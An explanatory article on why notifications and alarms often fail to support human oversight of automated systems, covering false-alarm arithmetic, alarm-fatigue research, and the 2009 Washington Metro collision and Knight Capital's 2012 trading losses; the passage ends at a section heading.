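# Reliability of notifications for human oversight of autonomous systems

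## What a notification must do for oversight to work

Human oversight of an autonomous system means that a person, the overseer, is responsible for watching the system and stepping in when necessary. The system might be a train-control network, a trading program, a driverless taxi or an AI agent that writes software. Overseers rarely watch these systems continuously, so they rely on notifications, which are messages meant to make them aware of a system's state, action or request. Their oversight can therefore be no better than the notifications they receive. If a warning never arrives, or goes unread among two hundred others, the overseer has almost no influence on the outcome.

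An approval request is a notification that presents a proposed action to the overseer, who permits it, refuses it or gives guidance. An everyday example is the box that appears on a phone when a newly installed app needs the phone's location. An alert signals that something may be wrong and that someone should respond. Colcombe's dissertation on automated alarm systems gives the example of the chime in a car when the driver has not fastened the seat belt. A digest gathers or summarises many events in one periodic message, as a monthly bank statement does.

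People can click "allow" on an approval request without reading it. An alert can be false. A digest can bury an important item or report it too late, for example three weeks after money has been lost.

### From event to correction

Suppose an automated payment system sends money to the wrong account. Before a person can correct the mistake, a detector has to register that something is wrong, the system has to send a message, and a channel such as an email server, pager network, or dashboard has to deliver it. The recipient then has to notice the message, understand it, and act while action still helps. A bank may be able to recall the payment only within the first hour.

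Every step depends on the one before it, since nobody can notice a message that never came. The chance of a correction is therefore a product of conditional probabilities, where the vertical bar means "given that":

P(correction) = P(detected) × P(delivered | detected) × P(noticed | delivered) × P(understood | noticed) × P(acted on in time | understood)

If, in a hypothetical system, detection succeeds with probability 0.95, delivery (including sending) with probability 0.99, and each of the three human steps with probability 0.9, the chance that a harmful event is corrected is 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 69%. Nearly a third of harmful events go uncorrected, although no step fails more than one time in ten. For a 95% chance of correction, each of the five steps would have to succeed about 99% of the time.

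In the same calculation, perfect delivery would raise the total by less than one percentage point, while raising the chance of noticing from 0.9 to 0.99 would bring it to about 75%. Unfortunately, delivery is the easiest step to measure, because servers keep logs, while the recipient's mental processes leave few traces. Even an acknowledgement, a recorded sign that a recipient has received or opened a notification, provides no evidence about the last two steps.

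The five factors can't be adjusted independently. A more sensitive detector raises the first by catching more harmful events, but it also sends more messages, most of them false alarms, which may well lower the third. The size of this trade-off depends on arithmetic that most people find surprising at first.

### Misses, false alarms and predictive value

A detector can fail by sending no alert when something harmful happens (a miss) or by sending one when nothing needs a response (a false alarm). Engineers usually describe a detector by the share of harmful events it catches and the share of harmless ones it wrongly flags. The overseer sees only the alerts, and needs to know how likely a given alert is to indicate a real problem. This is the predictive value, the share of alerts that are true.

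A detector with low error rates can still produce mostly false alerts when harmful actions are rare. Suppose an autonomous system takes 10,000 actions a day, 10 of them harmful, and its detector catches 95% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. On an average day, the overseer gets 9.5 true alerts and about 200 false ones (2% of 9,990), so more than 95% of the alerts are false.

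The result comes from the base rate, not from a fault in the detector. The base rate is the frequency of harmful events among all events, which in this example is one in a thousand. When harm is that rare, even a small error rate on harmless events can produce far more false alerts than true ones. For half the alerts to be true, the detector would have to flag fewer than one harmless action in a thousand while still catching 95% of the harmful ones. *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) makes the general point that predictive value is often low even for very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds.

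*Detecting Bioterror Attacks by Screening Blood Donors* works out what would happen if blood services tested every donation for signs of a biological attack. A test that correctly clears 99.99% of uninfected donations would still produce 1,390 false alarms a year, against an expected 3.7 true positives, and one that clears 99% would produce 139,000 false alarms.

The obvious remedy is to raise the threshold, the strength of evidence a detector needs before it alerts. Suppose the detector in the first example then catches 80% of harmful actions and flags 0.2% of harmless ones (these figures are also invented).

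| Per day | Low threshold | Raised threshold |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 9.5 | 8 |
| False alarms | about 200 | about 20 |
| All alerts | about 209 | about 28 |
| Predictive value | 4.5% | 29% |
| Harmful actions missed | 0.5 | 2 |

The overseer now gets about an eighth as many messages, and more than one in four is true. But the change also raises misses from one every two days to two a day.

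Whether raising the threshold is worthwhile depends on how false alarms affect the later steps. Overseers might notice only half of the alerts when they face 209 a day, but 90% when they face 28. If the other values stay the same, 38% of harmful actions would then be corrected at the low threshold and 58% at the raised one, even though the detector catches fewer of them at the raised threshold. The low threshold would lead to more corrections only if overseers still noticed over 76% of its alerts. The right setting therefore depends on how people respond to alerts, which no one can determine from the detector's specifications.

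*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* attributes the abundance of false alarms in safety-related workplaces to a "fail-safe approach", in which designers want to miss as few events as possible and so set thresholds so low that the slightest deviation from normal raises an alarm. Overseers also need warning early enough to act, but, as *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* points out, the earlier an alert comes, the greater the chance that the threat will disappear by itself and make the alert false.

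Overseers also have limited working hours. If each alert takes three minutes to investigate, 209 alerts take about ten and a half hours, and 28 take an hour and twenty-four minutes. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the state in which AI agents act faster and at greater scale than their overseers can follow. Repeated approval requests also wear down scrutiny until review becomes a reflex. An approval rate near 100% is then hard to interpret, because it could come from a careful reviewer of a well-behaved system or from an exhausted reviewer who has stopped reading the requests.

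### Ignoring alarms

Alarm fatigue is the decline in people's response to alerts after they have received many that needed no action. Experimental psychologists usually call it the cry-wolf effect. They measure it through compliance, which *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler) defines as the tendency to perform the action an alert calls for.

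Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, measured how the share of true alarms affects how often people respond. They gave 138 undergraduates a demanding hand-eye coordination task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, answering roughly a quarter of the alarms when a quarter were true. The rest followed an all-or-none strategy.

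Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true is a poor compromise for someone who cannot tell true alarms from false ones. If 25% of alarms are true, a person who answers a random 25% of them will, on average, miss three in four real emergencies. That person will also make the right decision on only 62.5% of alarms, compared with 75% for someone who ignores them all.

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports a cleaner test of the base-rate problem. In the first experiment, 56 students ran a simulated chemical plant, doing mental arithmetic to order supplies while an alarm system checked passing containers and showed a red light when it judged one faulty. In every condition, the system caught 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones. The researchers varied only how common faulty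 containers were, from about one in twenty to about four in five, which raised the alarm's predictive value from 0.1 to 0.9. After the students had practised, the researchers told them exactly how reliable the system was.

By the second block of trials, students whose alarms were true 10% of the time responded to about 16% of them, while those whose alarms were true 70% or 90% of the time responded to nearly all. The average response rates looked like probability matching, but individual students differed considerably. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, another 16 responded to some and ignored others, and three responded to nearly all.

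The students gained two points for a right decision and lost two for a wrong one, and they had no way to check whether an alarm was true. Let p be the predictive value, L the loss from leaving a true alert unanswered and C the loss from responding to a false one. Responding is worthwhile when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, that is, when p is greater than C / (C + L). The students' two losses were equal, so the break-even point was 0.5, and those whose alarms were usually false did best to ignore them all. Ignoring alarms also left more time for the arithmetic, and students whose alarms had low predictive values completed more orders.

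In real oversight, missing a harmful action is seldom only as bad as making a needless check. If it is a hundred times worse, the break-even predictive value falls to about 1%, and each of the 209 daily alerts in the earlier example is worth answering, even at a predictive value of 4.5%. But reprimanding overseers for alarm fatigue does not change the fact that they bear the burden of each check immediately, while the harm from a miss is rare and may fall on somebody else.

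Giving operators a quick way to check alarms may reduce the cry-wolf effect, in which people ignore alarms because many are false. In the second experiment of Manzey and colleagues, 80 students could open a display that showed for certain whether a container was faulty. The check took about eight seconds, and students could not work on their orders during that time. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when only 10% of alarms were true, checking was the most common response, and no student whose alarms were true 10% or 30% of the time ignored nearly all of them. Decisions about alarms were correct 98% of the time when 10% of alarms were true, but only 82% of the time when 70% were true, because students who mostly trusted their alarms skipped the check more often.

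Those checks took time. Students in the three groups with the lowest predictive values completed about 61 orders on average, compared with about 75 in the first experiment. A third experiment, with 60 students, lengthened the check to about 14 seconds, and most people still kept checking. The benefit weakened only in a fourth experiment, when the researchers increased the workload by adding another task. Those conditions are probably the closest to a real control room.

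Whether people can verify alarms may also explain why the studies differ on how many people respond to every alarm or to none. In Bliss's review of his own experiments, as summarised by Manzey and colleagues, at most 12% of participants responded this way when they could verify alarms, and up to 52% did when they could not.

False alarms do damage even when people respond to them. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students keep a drifting ball on target with a joystick while monitoring a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The students had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range. One group had no alarm, and a second had a perfect one. The third group's alarm sounded for all 40 failures but also 32 times when nothing had failed, so 56% of its alarms were correct. The fourth group's alarm was never false but missed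 32 of the 40 failures.

After a true alarm, students with the perfect system responded in 0.41 seconds. Those with the system prone to false alarms took 1.69 seconds, longer than the 0.91 seconds taken by the group with no alarm. They agreed with 93% of the true alarms, so they were still paying attention to them, but they were probably checking the gauge before believing them. They also told failures from non-failures less accurately than the group with no alarm, so this alarm was worse than none. The alarm that missed four failures in five did no such harm, and students responded in 0.37 seconds when it sounded.

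These experiments used students, short sessions and alarms that came every few seconds or minutes. They are much better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size in someone who has had the same job for six years. None of them tested a predictive value as low as 4.5%. Results from driving studies are also less consistent. In one experiment in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, participants ignored the warnings whether or not they were reliable, and the paper cites simulator studies in which drivers complied at similar rates despite different numbers of false alarms. Response rate varied predictably with predictive value in some laboratory experiments, but designers should measure this relationship in a real system before relying on it.

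### Trusting silence

The opposite failure is to assume that all is well because no alert has come. Meyer and colleagues use "reliance" to mean the tendency not to act as long as no alert sounds. An alarm is useful only if the overseer relies on it to some degree, since an overseer who kept checking everything would gain nothing from it. Reliance becomes over-reliance when the overseer trusts the absence of alerts more than the system's reliability warrants.

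Ignoring alarms and assuming that no alarm means no problem are failures that need different fixes. People who ignore alarms have received them but discounted them, so fewer false alarms or an easier way to check each one should help. Changing an alert's wording, sound or color cannot help when the system never sends the alert.

Findings conflict on whether false alarms also make people trust an alarm less when it is silent. In theory they should not, because an alarm that sounds too often can still be perfectly dependable when quiet. But in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, students with the false-alarm-prone system did worse at the joystick task than those with the perfect alarm even while no alarm was sounding, which suggests that they were checking the gauge when they had no reason to. One proposed explanation is that false alarms are so noticeable and annoying that people come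 to regard the whole system as error-prone. Manzey and colleagues found no such effect. Their students relied on the green light according to how often it was right, regardless of how many red lights had been false.

Participants in both experiments were told how reliable the alarm was, but most overseers are not. They can discover a false alarm by looking into it, but they may never discover a miss. In the example of 10,000 daily actions, the low-threshold detector stays silent on about 9,790, of which on average half of one is harmful, so its silence is correct 99.99% of the time. But because harm is rare, the silence of a broken detector that never alerted would also be correct 99.9% of the time. Weeks without an alert therefore show very little about whether the detector works, or whether the email server behind it is still delivering anything.

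Recent work with AI coding agents shows that people readily take the absence of an error message as evidence of quality. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 participants completed Python programming tasks with an agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes contained a defect that the automated checks did not catch, and sometimes visibly failed those checks. Participants readily identified the faulty output when the failure was visible, but they often missed the silent defects and remained confident. Many had checked the code, but in generic ways that could not have exposed the fault. In interviews before the experiment, one of the 12 regular AI users said they did not go through much of an agent's work "unless it is not working".

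Researchers distinguish two forms of over-reliance on automation. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues link automation bias to wrong advice, which the person follows, and complacency to missing advice, where the person fails to notice what the automation left out. Both tend to grow with good experience of a system, and they are hard to train away because that experience is usually accurate. The classic statement of the problem is Bainbridge's *Ironies of automation* (1983). As *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) summarizes it, automating routine work leaves people with the hardest remaining task, monitoring for the unexpected, while degrading their skill at it.

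People are also bad at sustained watching, which limits how far overseers can rely on it instead of notifications. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces the evidence back to experiments N. H. Mackworth published in 1948, in which people watched for occasional brief signals over long periods. Detection fell, and the decline, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement, was robust after the first half hour. Later studies found that reaction times lengthen as well. In one experiment that the review describes, researchers varied the share of trials with a target from 2% to 36%, and people caught a larger proportion of the targets when targets were more common. An overseer watching for ten harmful actions among ten thousand faces a rate of 0.1%, well below the lowest in that experiment.

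More than 75 years of research have not settled why attention declines (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026, *Advances in vigilance research*). People may become worse at telling signals from background, become more reluctant to report a signal they are unsure of, or stop looking. Klein and Feltmate note that the third possibility is hard to distinguish from a mixture of the first two in the usual data.

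The evidence on what helps is better. Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. In a later experiment, people watched a clock-like device for an occasional double step of its pointer while also responding to flashes of light. A 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced both missed signals and the slowing of their responses.

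## Washington Metro, 2009: thousands of track alarms a week

Shortly before 5 p.m. on June 22, 2009, a Washington Metro train ran into the back of a stopped train on the Red Line near Fort Totten station. Nine people died, including the driver of the moving train, and 52 went to the hospital. Both trains relied on an automatic system to keep them apart. Controllers downtown oversaw the line on screens, and for five days their software had been raising alarms about the stretch of track where the collision happened.

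*Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) reconstructs both the technical fault and what the controllers could see. It is the official accident report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The transit authority, WMATA, runs the Metro.

### How the system detected trains, and lost one

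Metro's automatic train control dates from the early 1970s. It divides the track into blocks between 39 and 1,565 feet long, each with its own track circuit, about 3,000 in all. A transmitter at one end of the block sends a coded signal through the rails to a receiver at the other end. If the signal arrives, a relay switches on and the system treats the block as vacant. When a train enters, its wheels and axles connect the two rails and divert the signal before it reaches the receiver. The relay switches off, and the system treats the block as occupied.

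Engineers call this design fail-safe because most faults stop the signal, just as a train does. If a wire breaks, for example, the system keeps trains out of an empty block, which is annoying but harmless. The dangerous fault is the opposite one, in which the receiver picks up something that resembles the signal while a train is in the block.

The system also uses the rails to send each train its permitted speed. It sends these commands only into blocks where it detects a train, and a train that receives no command stops. An undetected train therefore stops, while the system lets the train behind it proceed as if the track were clear.

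On June 17, five days before the collision, a crew replaced a component of circuit B2-304, which covered a 738-foot block about half a mile north of Fort Totten. To get the circuit working with the new part, the crew raised the transmitter's power from 30% to 55%, well within its specification. At that setting, the transmitter's amplifier produced stray pulses that traveled through the metal equipment racks into the receiver. The pulses were similar enough to the real signal to keep the relay switched on. After that, the circuit missed almost every train that crossed it.

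This did no harm at first because the trains were moving. A train entering the block lost its speed command and began to slow, but it coasted into the next block and got the command back. Drivers often lost speed commands briefly when following another train closely, and the NTSB found no record that anyone had reported the loss.

Train 214 entered the block in rush-hour traffic, close behind another train. The driver of train 214 was operating it manually, against the rules, and had slowed to about 25 mph although he was allowed to go 45. When the speed command disappeared, the train was moving too slowly to reach the next block and stopped with its whole length inside B2-304. The driver assumed that the train ahead was holding him up, and waited. Train 112 had also stopped, farther back, but after 39 seconds the system sent it a 55 mph speed command. A curve and a fence hid train 214. The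 driver of train 112 applied the emergency brake before the impact, but by the time she could see train 214 fully, it was too late to stop.

### What the controllers saw

The control center had three consoles, each normally staffed by two controllers. One talked to drivers by radio and the other set routes and signals. They had separate track displays and shared one screen for alarms. On the displays, each block was a rectangle, gray when vacant and red when occupied, and a train was a row of red rectangles with a numbered arrow at one end. From recorded data, the NTSB reconstructed the last minute or so:

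| Time | On the track | On the screen |
|---|---|---|
| 4:57:02 | Train 214 is about to enter B2-304 | Train 214 occupies B2-304 and the block behind it |
| 4:57:19 | Train 214 has stopped inside B2-304, and train 112 is getting its command to go | Train 214 appears only in the block behind, which has a white symbol for a faulty circuit. B2-304 looks vacant and healthy |
| 4:57:38 | Train 214 is still there | Train 214's label disappears |
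| 4:57:39 | Train 112 is approaching | Train 214 is gone, and train 112 appears two blocks ahead of its true position |
| 4:57:46 | Train 112 is still approaching | Train 112 occupies three blocks, all apparently working normally |
| 4:58:10 | The trains have collided | Only train 112 appears, with a line showing that the track has lost power |

Train 214's label disappeared 30 seconds before the collision cut the power at 4:58:08. An alarm at that moment would have given a controller less than half a minute to notice it, work out what it meant and radio the right driver, because the driver would also have needed time to brake. Controllers could not override the speed commands that kept trains apart. The NTSB points out that the displays were not designed to warn of imminent collisions. The first sign a controller noticed was the power loss. He called train 112, got no answer, and then heard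 the driver of train 214 reporting the crash.

The better opportunity came in the preceding five days, when the same circuit failed under one train after another and there was plenty of time to send a technician.

### Rules for getting rid of nuisance alarms

The control center's software compared each circuit with its neighbors and raised an alarm when the pattern made no sense. A "failed occupied" alarm meant that a single block showed as occupied with no train in front of or behind it. A "failed vacant" alarm meant that a block showed as empty when the surrounding blocks implied a train was there. For example, a train might appear to have a gap in the middle, or to leave its blocks without arriving in the next one.

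The first alarm usually indicated a fault that would cause delays. The second could mean that the system had lost a train.

The control center recorded about 5,000 failed-occupied and 3,000 failed-vacant alarms a week. About 100 of the 3,000 track circuits produced most of both kinds. If "most" means just over half, those 100 circuits averaged at least 40 alarms a week each, while the other 2,900 averaged fewer than 1.5.

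Many of the alarms came from "bobbing" circuits, which flip from vacant to occupied and back with no train present. One bobbing circuit can set off a cascade of both types of alarm. Because this happened so often, WMATA classified both types as minor. If nobody acknowledged a minor alarm within 60 seconds, the computer acknowledged and deleted it. A major alarm, by contrast, had to be acknowledged by a controller and deleted by hand, usually by someone at the maintenance desk.

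An acknowledgement in the records could therefore mean only that a minute had passed.

The red or white symbol for a faulty circuit stayed on the track display after the alarm message had gone, but returned to normal once the software stopped detecting a problem. B2-304 could therefore fail while a train was on it, trigger an alarm and a symbol, and appear normal again soon afterwards. The NTSB concluded that this hid both the presence and the severity of possible circuit failures.

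Another rule removed "ghost trains". The software inferred trains from patterns of occupied blocks, so a bobbing circuit could make it display a train that did not exist. If all the occupied blocks under a displayed train disappeared for 30 seconds, the software removed the train without an alarm. It created and removed more than 1,000 ghost trains a week. The NTSB attributes the removal of train 214's label to rules of this type, though the software had others that the agency does not describe.

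Each rule solved a real problem. Without the 30-second rule, the controllers' maps would have filled with imaginary trains, and nobody could expect controllers to click through 8,000 alarms a week about circuits that mostly corrected themselves. But a bobbing circuit and a circuit that has lost a train produce much the same data, and the rules treated them alike. As a result, a stationary train carrying passengers met the software's criteria for an imaginary train in the last minute before the collision.

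An alarm for every removed train would have added more than 1,000 alarms a week. If only one of the removals that week was a real train rather than a ghost, fewer than one alarm in a thousand would have been true, and controllers would probably soon have started to ignore them.

A narrower rule might have worked better. The software had the number and destination of most real trains, because equipment at stations read them as the trains passed. It could have removed unidentified trains silently and raised a major alarm when an identified one disappeared between stations. This rule would still have produced some false alarms, because the software sometimes attached a real train's label to the wrong blocks, as it did with train 112 at 4:57:39.

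The NTSB does not report how many of the 3,000 weekly failed-vacant alarms were dangerous, but later tests suggest that few came from the kind of fault found at Fort Totten. Between October and December 2009, technicians tested 1,482 circuits and found stray pulses reaching the receiver in 82. WMATA judged the pulses strong enough to need correction in eight of those. Any single alarm was therefore probably very unlikely to indicate a lost train. But the faults were concentrated in particular circuits, so a simple weekly count of alarms for each circuit would have revealed one that went from failing occasionally to failing under nearly every train, even though each alarm looked like thousands of others.

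### Other warnings that went nowhere

The crew that installed the new part on June 17 also saw B2-304 bobbing. They tried another component, watched two trains go through, and told the maintenance desk that the circuit was still bobbing before they went off duty. The crew leader said that the circuit had detected the first train correctly, but the recorded data show that it had not.

The maintenance desk opened a work order at 6:50 that morning. Senior maintenance managers reviewed open "incident tickets", and this work order had no ticket attached, so it never appeared on their lists. Nobody acted on it in the five days before the collision. WMATA completed nine other repair orders in that time, and its superintendent of communications testified that most completed maintenance work concerned problems that stopped controllers from setting routes. The installation crew's supervisor told investigators,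 "The mentality now is move trains." A faulty circuit that let trains through did not delay service, so its repair could wait.

A second crew tested the circuit during routine maintenance within about a day of the installation. They saw it bobbing but did not know about the work order. They did not report the problem because it cleared while they were there and the circuit had passed their test. For that test, technicians lay a wire across the rails to imitate a train's axle. The crew placed the wire near the transmitter, where B2-304 could still detect it, but the circuit would have failed if they had placed it in the middle of the block.

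WMATA's engineers had known about this weakness since June 2005, when a circuit near Rosslyn station failed to detect two stopped trains in succession. The drivers behind them braked by hand and estimated that they had stopped about 50 and 20 feet short. Nobody reported the incident as a detection failure. An engineer learned of it about an hour and a half later, when he overheard someone mention emergency braking in the tunnel. He and two colleagues checked the data and immediately took a sound precaution, stopping any train from entering that section until staff had confirmed that the previous one had left.

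The engineers then issued a bulletin that required technicians to test the middle of each block as well. According to NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2010), a letter to WMATA's general manager, investigators interviewed five technicians and one supervisor who had all been doing this type of work when the bulletin came out, and none of them knew of it. WMATA had required employees to sign for bulletins since the 1990s, after a fatal communication failure led the NTSB to ask for proof that staff had received and understood them. But WMATA never checked whether the people who signed had understood the bulletin or changed how they worked. It kept the signatures for only two years, so investigators could not find out whether these technicians had signed for the 2005 bulletin.

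After the Rosslyn incident, the engineers also wrote a program to search recorded data for lost trains. A four-car train takes at least three seconds to leave a block after entering the next one, so if a block showed as vacant sooner than that, its circuit had probably lost the train. The program detected lost trains much better than the control center's alarms did, because a bobbing circuit in an empty block would not normally produce the same sequence.

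The engineers first ran the program weekly, then handed it to the maintenance department with a recommendation to check three hours of peak service once a month. Managers said that staff were running it, some of them weekly, but WMATA's superintendent of communications found no records of this. A monthly check on a random day would have had about a one in six chance of catching the fault at Fort Totten, which lasted five days. After the collision, WMATA began running a modified version twice a day on the previous 24 hours of data, which should find such a fault within a day, but only after the circuit has failed to detect a train.

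### What the investigators concluded

The NTSB considered whether controllers could have prevented the collision by acting on the alarms of the previous five days. It found that they "could not have been expected to be aware of the impending collision", because of the design of the information system and because the number of alarms would have "thoroughly desensitized" them. It also noted that it was unclear what controllers were supposed to do about these alarms.

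That last observation matters as much as the number of alarms, because a controller who noticed all 3,000 failed-vacant alarms would still have needed to know whether to call a driver, stop the trains, or tell maintenance and carry on. The alarms went to people whose job was to keep traffic moving, while the engineers who could interpret the data were elsewhere and might not look at it for a month.

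The investigators gave two probable causes: the circuit's electronics failed, and WMATA had not made the 2005 test standard practice. Contributing causes included WMATA's lack of a safety culture, its poor monitoring of the train-control system, and weak oversight by its board and by outside regulators. The manufacturer had also failed to provide a maintenance plan that would have detected the stray pulses.

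Three days after the collision, a WMATA committee gave the board a safety presentation that illustrated the safety-culture problem. It covered derailments, faulty door operations, and injuries in stations, in parking lots and on escalators. It left out the unresolved findings of earlier safety audits, which WMATA's safety plan required the general manager to report to the board regularly. The NTSB thought that managers had learned to tolerate faults in train control, and that technicians, controllers and drivers had followed their lead.

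On July 13, 2009, three weeks after the collision, the NTSB urged WMATA to check track data in real time for lost trains and to generate alerts automatically. The alerts were to lead immediately to stopping trains or restricting their speed. This would fill the gap that the investigators had found by tying each alert to a response. But automatic stops are practical only if false alarms are rare. Stopping traffic for each of 3,000 failed-vacant alarms a week would mean more than 400 stops a day. WMATA said its first step would be a better detection method with fewer false alarms, and the NTSB supported that.

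In 2010 the agency also asked WMATA to remove all circuit modules of the type that had failed, review recorded operating data regularly, and set up a system for employees to report safety problems without punishment. It wanted WMATA to make sure employees received safety bulletins, understood what the bulletins required and did it.

### What the oil industry had learned

Refineries and chemical plants had the same problem much earlier. In old control rooms, every alarm needed its own light, wiring and panel space, so adding one often meant giving up another. Computerized control, which spread in the 1980s, made alarms almost free. Installers routinely set alarms at 20% and 80% of every measurement's range, and operating mistakes usually led to another alarm.

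The explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on July 24, 1994, is a well-known example of the consequences. A thunderstorm had disturbed the whole site, and by late morning the staff had shut down every unit except one. According to Direction risques chimiques' *Explosion et incendies Raffinerie Texaco*, a Belgian government summary, a low-level alarm in that unit led several valves to close. One valve did not reopen, although the control room's display showed that it had, and several vessels overfilled. Process Engineering's *Luck helped mitigate Texaco fire* reports that operators eventually tried to vent the excess to a flare, but the flare system overloaded, a corroded pipe gave way and about 20 tonnes of vapor and liquid escaped. The explosion happened on a Sunday, when few people were at work. It injured 26 people, and rebuilding cost about £48 million.

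*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, lists the false valve reading among the causes. It also criticizes displays that gave no overview of the process, and so many alarms that operators became less effective. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *milford haven incident summary 24 jul 94* includes among its lessons that each alarm should have a documented response and that there should be no more alarms than an operator can monitor.

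Both lessons are now part of the industry's standards. An association of plant operators published the British guide EEMUA 191 in 1999. The American standard ISA-18.2 followed in 2009, and the international standard IEC 62682 builds on it. All three apply to refineries, power stations and similar plants, so WMATA did not have to follow them, but they are a useful benchmark for any control room.

The standards define an alarm as a signal that requires a timely response from the operator. Information that doesn't require one belongs in a log, on a status display or in a message to somebody else. Before an alarm goes into service, a team is supposed to write down its likely cause, what happens if nobody responds, what the operator should do and how long the operator has. The alarm's priority depends on the severity of the consequences and the time available. As a rule of thumb, about 80% of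 alarms should have low priority, 15% medium and 5% high, because operators can't tell which alarms to handle first if all of them are marked high.

ISA-18.2 suggests that about 150 alarms a day, or one every ten minutes, are very likely acceptable for one operator, and that about 300 a day are the most one can manage. These long-term averages can hide alarm floods, which the standard defines as more than ten alarms in ten minutes for one operator. Floods should take up less than 1% of the time. In the last minutes at Milford Haven, alarms arrived at about 25 times the flood threshold.

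The standards allow operators to shelve an alarm, which means suppressing it for a limited time, for example when they know its sensor is broken. The system keeps a record, shows which alarms are shelved and restores them when the time runs out. Designers can also set rules that suppress alarms automatically when they mean nothing, such as a low-flow alarm on a pump that someone has switched off. Under the standards, designers should justify and document these rules.

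### Metro's alarms by the same measure

Metro's 8,000 weekly track alarms, spread evenly over three consoles, come to about 380 per console per day, or about one every four minutes. This rate is two and a half times the rate classed as very likely acceptable in ISA-18.2, and about a quarter above the standard's maximum.

The comparison is rough. Each console normally had two controllers, who would each have received about 190 alarms a day if they had divided them equally. But they shared one alarm screen, and sometimes one person worked a console alone. The figure also excludes other types of alarm, so the full load was higher. Alarms are rarely spread evenly, either. On the morning of June 17, track circuit B2-304 usually gave a false report of a train at least once every 30 seconds. If each report was brief and raised its own alarm, this circuit alone would have produced about 20 alarms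 in ten minutes, twice the threshold for a flood.

WMATA arguably departed from these standards more seriously in how it handled alarms than in how many it had. Its average of 380 a day was moderately above the limit of 300, and plenty of plants have done worse. But WMATA gave its two track alarms the same priority because both were frequent, whereas the standards base priority on consequences. A failed-occupied alarm usually meant a delay, while a failed-vacant alarm could mean that a train was invisible to the one behind it. Controllers also had no clear response to either alarm, so the two hardly met the standards' definition of an alarm.

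Automatic deletion also differed from shelving. An operator who shelves an alarm decides that a particular piece of equipment is unreliable for now, and the alarm comes back. WMATA had made a single decision about all 3,000 circuits, and the software applied it to each new alarm without reminding anyone that a fault remained. Counting the alarms that controllers had to handle would have made the system look excellent, because they didn't have to handle any of these.

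Designers often treat chattering alarms by adding a short delay, so that an alarm sounds only if the fault persists, but that would probably have failed here. A six-car Metro train traveling at 45 mph crosses a 738-foot block in about 18 seconds, so a 30-second delay would have hidden most of the failures of B2-304 along with the bobbing.

Repairing the worst track circuits would have been safer. If the 100 worst circuits produced more than half of the alarms, fixing them would have reduced the load to fewer than 190 alarms per console per day, well below the maximum, while keeping every warning about the other 2,900. WMATA would then have had a much stronger case for requiring a person to respond to every failed-vacant alarm.

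## Knight Capital, 2012: 97 error emails that nobody acted on

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, its software bought and sold shares that nobody had ordered, and the firm lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. In the hour and a half before the market opened, one of its systems had sent staff 97 emails about an error with the same cause as the unordered trades. The firm had never meant these emails as alarms, so its problem differed from that of Washington Metro's controllers, who had a screen for alarms but got far too many of them.

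The main public account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

### How one server kept the old program

The fault was in a router called SMARS, a program that split customers' orders and sent the pieces to exchanges. An order to buy 5,000 shares might leave the router as ten orders for 500. The router had to count the shares it had bought so that it would stop at 5,000.

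The router contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counting step to another point in the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. The move had broken it, so if anything activated Power Peg, it would keep sending orders after the customer's order was filled.

In July 2012, Knight prepared the router for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors, due to start on August 1. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg. It reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on, a yes-or-no marker on each order. Knight installed the code in stages from July 27, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the installation, and no written procedure required a check. An order with the flag would run the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

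### Why the emails gave no warning

On August 1, Knight received some orders for pre-market trading. At about 8:01 a.m., as the router processed them, an internal system began sending automatic emails to a group of staff. The emails named the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". The system sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30, or about one every 55 seconds on average.

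Knight's system detected the problem and delivered emails about it to staff almost 90 minutes before the market opened. But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not review them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before the opening or used them afterwards to find the fault.

Nobody was required to respond to the 97 emails, so by the refinery industry's standards they were log entries rather than alerts. To make them alerts, Knight would have had to assign someone to respond, set a deadline for the response and write down what to do first. An instruction might have read, "If the router rejects orders for an unfamiliar reason on the day of a release, the release engineer switches the new program off until we know why."

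A group address is a poor substitute for this, because every recipient can assume that a colleague is looking into the problem. Copying in more people would probably have made that assumption more likely. Even when someone notices a warning sign, it may not reach the person who needs it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the significance of signs an internal team saw in late May was not apparent to the leaders of an incident response in early July.

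### Forty-five minutes

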